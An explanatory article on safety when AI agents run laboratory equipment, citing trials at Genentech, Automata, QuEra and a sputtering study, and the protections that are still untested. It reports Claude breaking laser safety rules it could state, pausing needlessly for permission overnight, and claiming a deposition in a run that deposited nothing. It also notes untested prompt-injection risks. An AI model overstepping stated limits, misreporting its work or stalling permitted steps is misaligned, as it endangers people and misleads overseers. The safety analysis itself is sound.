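At Genentech, a biotechnology company, Claude ran a protein test with a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader. It recovered by itself when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip. But when bubbles in a sample caused errors, Claude mistook the errors for a software fault and retried in the same well. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, reports that retrying produced more foam. Experts had to explain that the problem was physical. They told Claude to move to a clean well and mix less, and it did so for the rest of the run.

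Each retry was an ordinary pipetting command, so a range check would probably have accepted it. A limit on attempts per well would have stopped the agent even if nothing had detected the foam. Here the retries spoiled a sample, but retrying the same way would be dangerous with a liquid that heats up when stirred.

Alternatively, the agent can propose a recovery and other software can decide whether to carry it out. Automata (2026), a laboratory automation company, demonstrated this with a plate left in the wrong place. Claude diagnosed the problem and suggested a fix, and the company's platform assessed the suggestion before changing the plan. The vendor's demonstration covered only one kind of fault, and the platform would still need information about foam to reject a bad response to it.

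Three mistakes also got past the safety layer of the sputtering system. An operator forgot to load a sample, and the machine ran the whole recipe on an empty holder because no sensor checked for a sample. The recipe that missed its target by 20% passed every automatic check. The bottom layer of each mirror was about a third thinner than intended because the agent relied on a deposition rate that did not hold for a thick layer. Measurements after the runs revealed all three mistakes, which is soon enough to reject a mirror but would be too late if a mistake could injure someone.

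An agent may break a limit even after being told about it. *I gave Claude a laser*, a blog post, describes a small home experiment in which Claude was connected to a power supply and a laser diode. Claude could state the safety rules and explain why they mattered, but it broke them because it did not check its actions against them. Specific numbers worked much better than general instructions. This is one informal experiment, but it supports giving agents exact limits and enforcing those limits outside the agent.

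An agent can also be too cautious. noze reports that at QuEra, Claude often paused to ask permission for steps it considered slightly risky, so some experiments waited all night for an answer. The team preferred this to recklessness. Unlike an idle laser experiment, a heated flask may not be able to wait until morning, so the device still needs a safe state it can reach while the agent waits.

### When the connection misleads the agent

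The sputtering trial is unusually useful because the researchers reported 16 defects in the software, its settings and its documentation. They also identified hazards that would affect any agent using a similar connection.

A successful reply meant only that the control software had accepted a command, not that the machine had carried it out. In one case, the software silently discarded a badly formed command, so the sender could believe a power supply was on when it was off. If the connection dropped, the sender could not tell whether its last command had taken effect. The software repeats only requests for information, because resending a command to act might make the machine act twice.

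Stopping the machine was also complicated. An abort command returned a reply long before the machine was safe, because the full shutdown took about 30 seconds. If a recipe had opened a dialog box, the shutdown could stall until someone closed the box. When a fault paused a recipe, the machine closed no valves and left the gas flowing, because nobody had defined what it should do while paused.

These are faults in the equipment's software, and they could mislead a human programmer as easily as an agent. An engineer also needs to know about them to calculate how quickly a device reaches its safe state. On the storage tank, an extra 30 seconds at full flow would raise the water by 0.6 m.

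The agent's reports also contained errors. For example, it claimed to have deposited part of a layer in a run that deposited nothing. None of these errors entered a recipe, but they are another reason for the device to keep its own log.

### Missing tests

None of these trials measured the risk to people. QuEra's test laser was in a working laboratory with people walking past, but the company measured whether the laser recovered, not whether anyone could be exposed to the beam. Several trials used robot arms, but no report describes testing what happens when a person reaches into the arm's path.

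The trials also provide little evidence about equipment that fails while an agent is using it. No team reports disabling a sensor to see whether independent protection would take over, or cutting the connection halfway through a dangerous movement. In one sputtering run, the agent's process failed because its login credentials expired, and another AI session had to resume the work. This failure was accidental, so it does not show how the system would respond if the agent stopped at the most dangerous moment.

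In QuEra's laser-tuning work, some of the settings Claude tried made the laser lose its lock, and the system detected this and restored the previous setting. None of the about 12,500 trials made the laser jump to a different frequency. Restoring the setting after a failure is safe here only because a lost lock does no lasting damage. It can't repair a broken centrifuge rotor, so a centrifuge needs protection that acts before the rotor fails.

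The trials also do not show how agents on real equipment respond to hostile text in a web page or device description. The trapped-ion team tested its filter against scripts designed to get past it, but did not measure how often hostile text would lead the agent to write such a script.

Many of the missing tests do not need an agent. An engineer can send a forbidden command directly, unplug the network or press the emergency stop during a movement, and repeat each test hundreds of times. By the 3/n rule, 300 trials of one fault without a failure would show that the protection probably fails in no more than about 1% of similar cases, whichever model later sends the commands.
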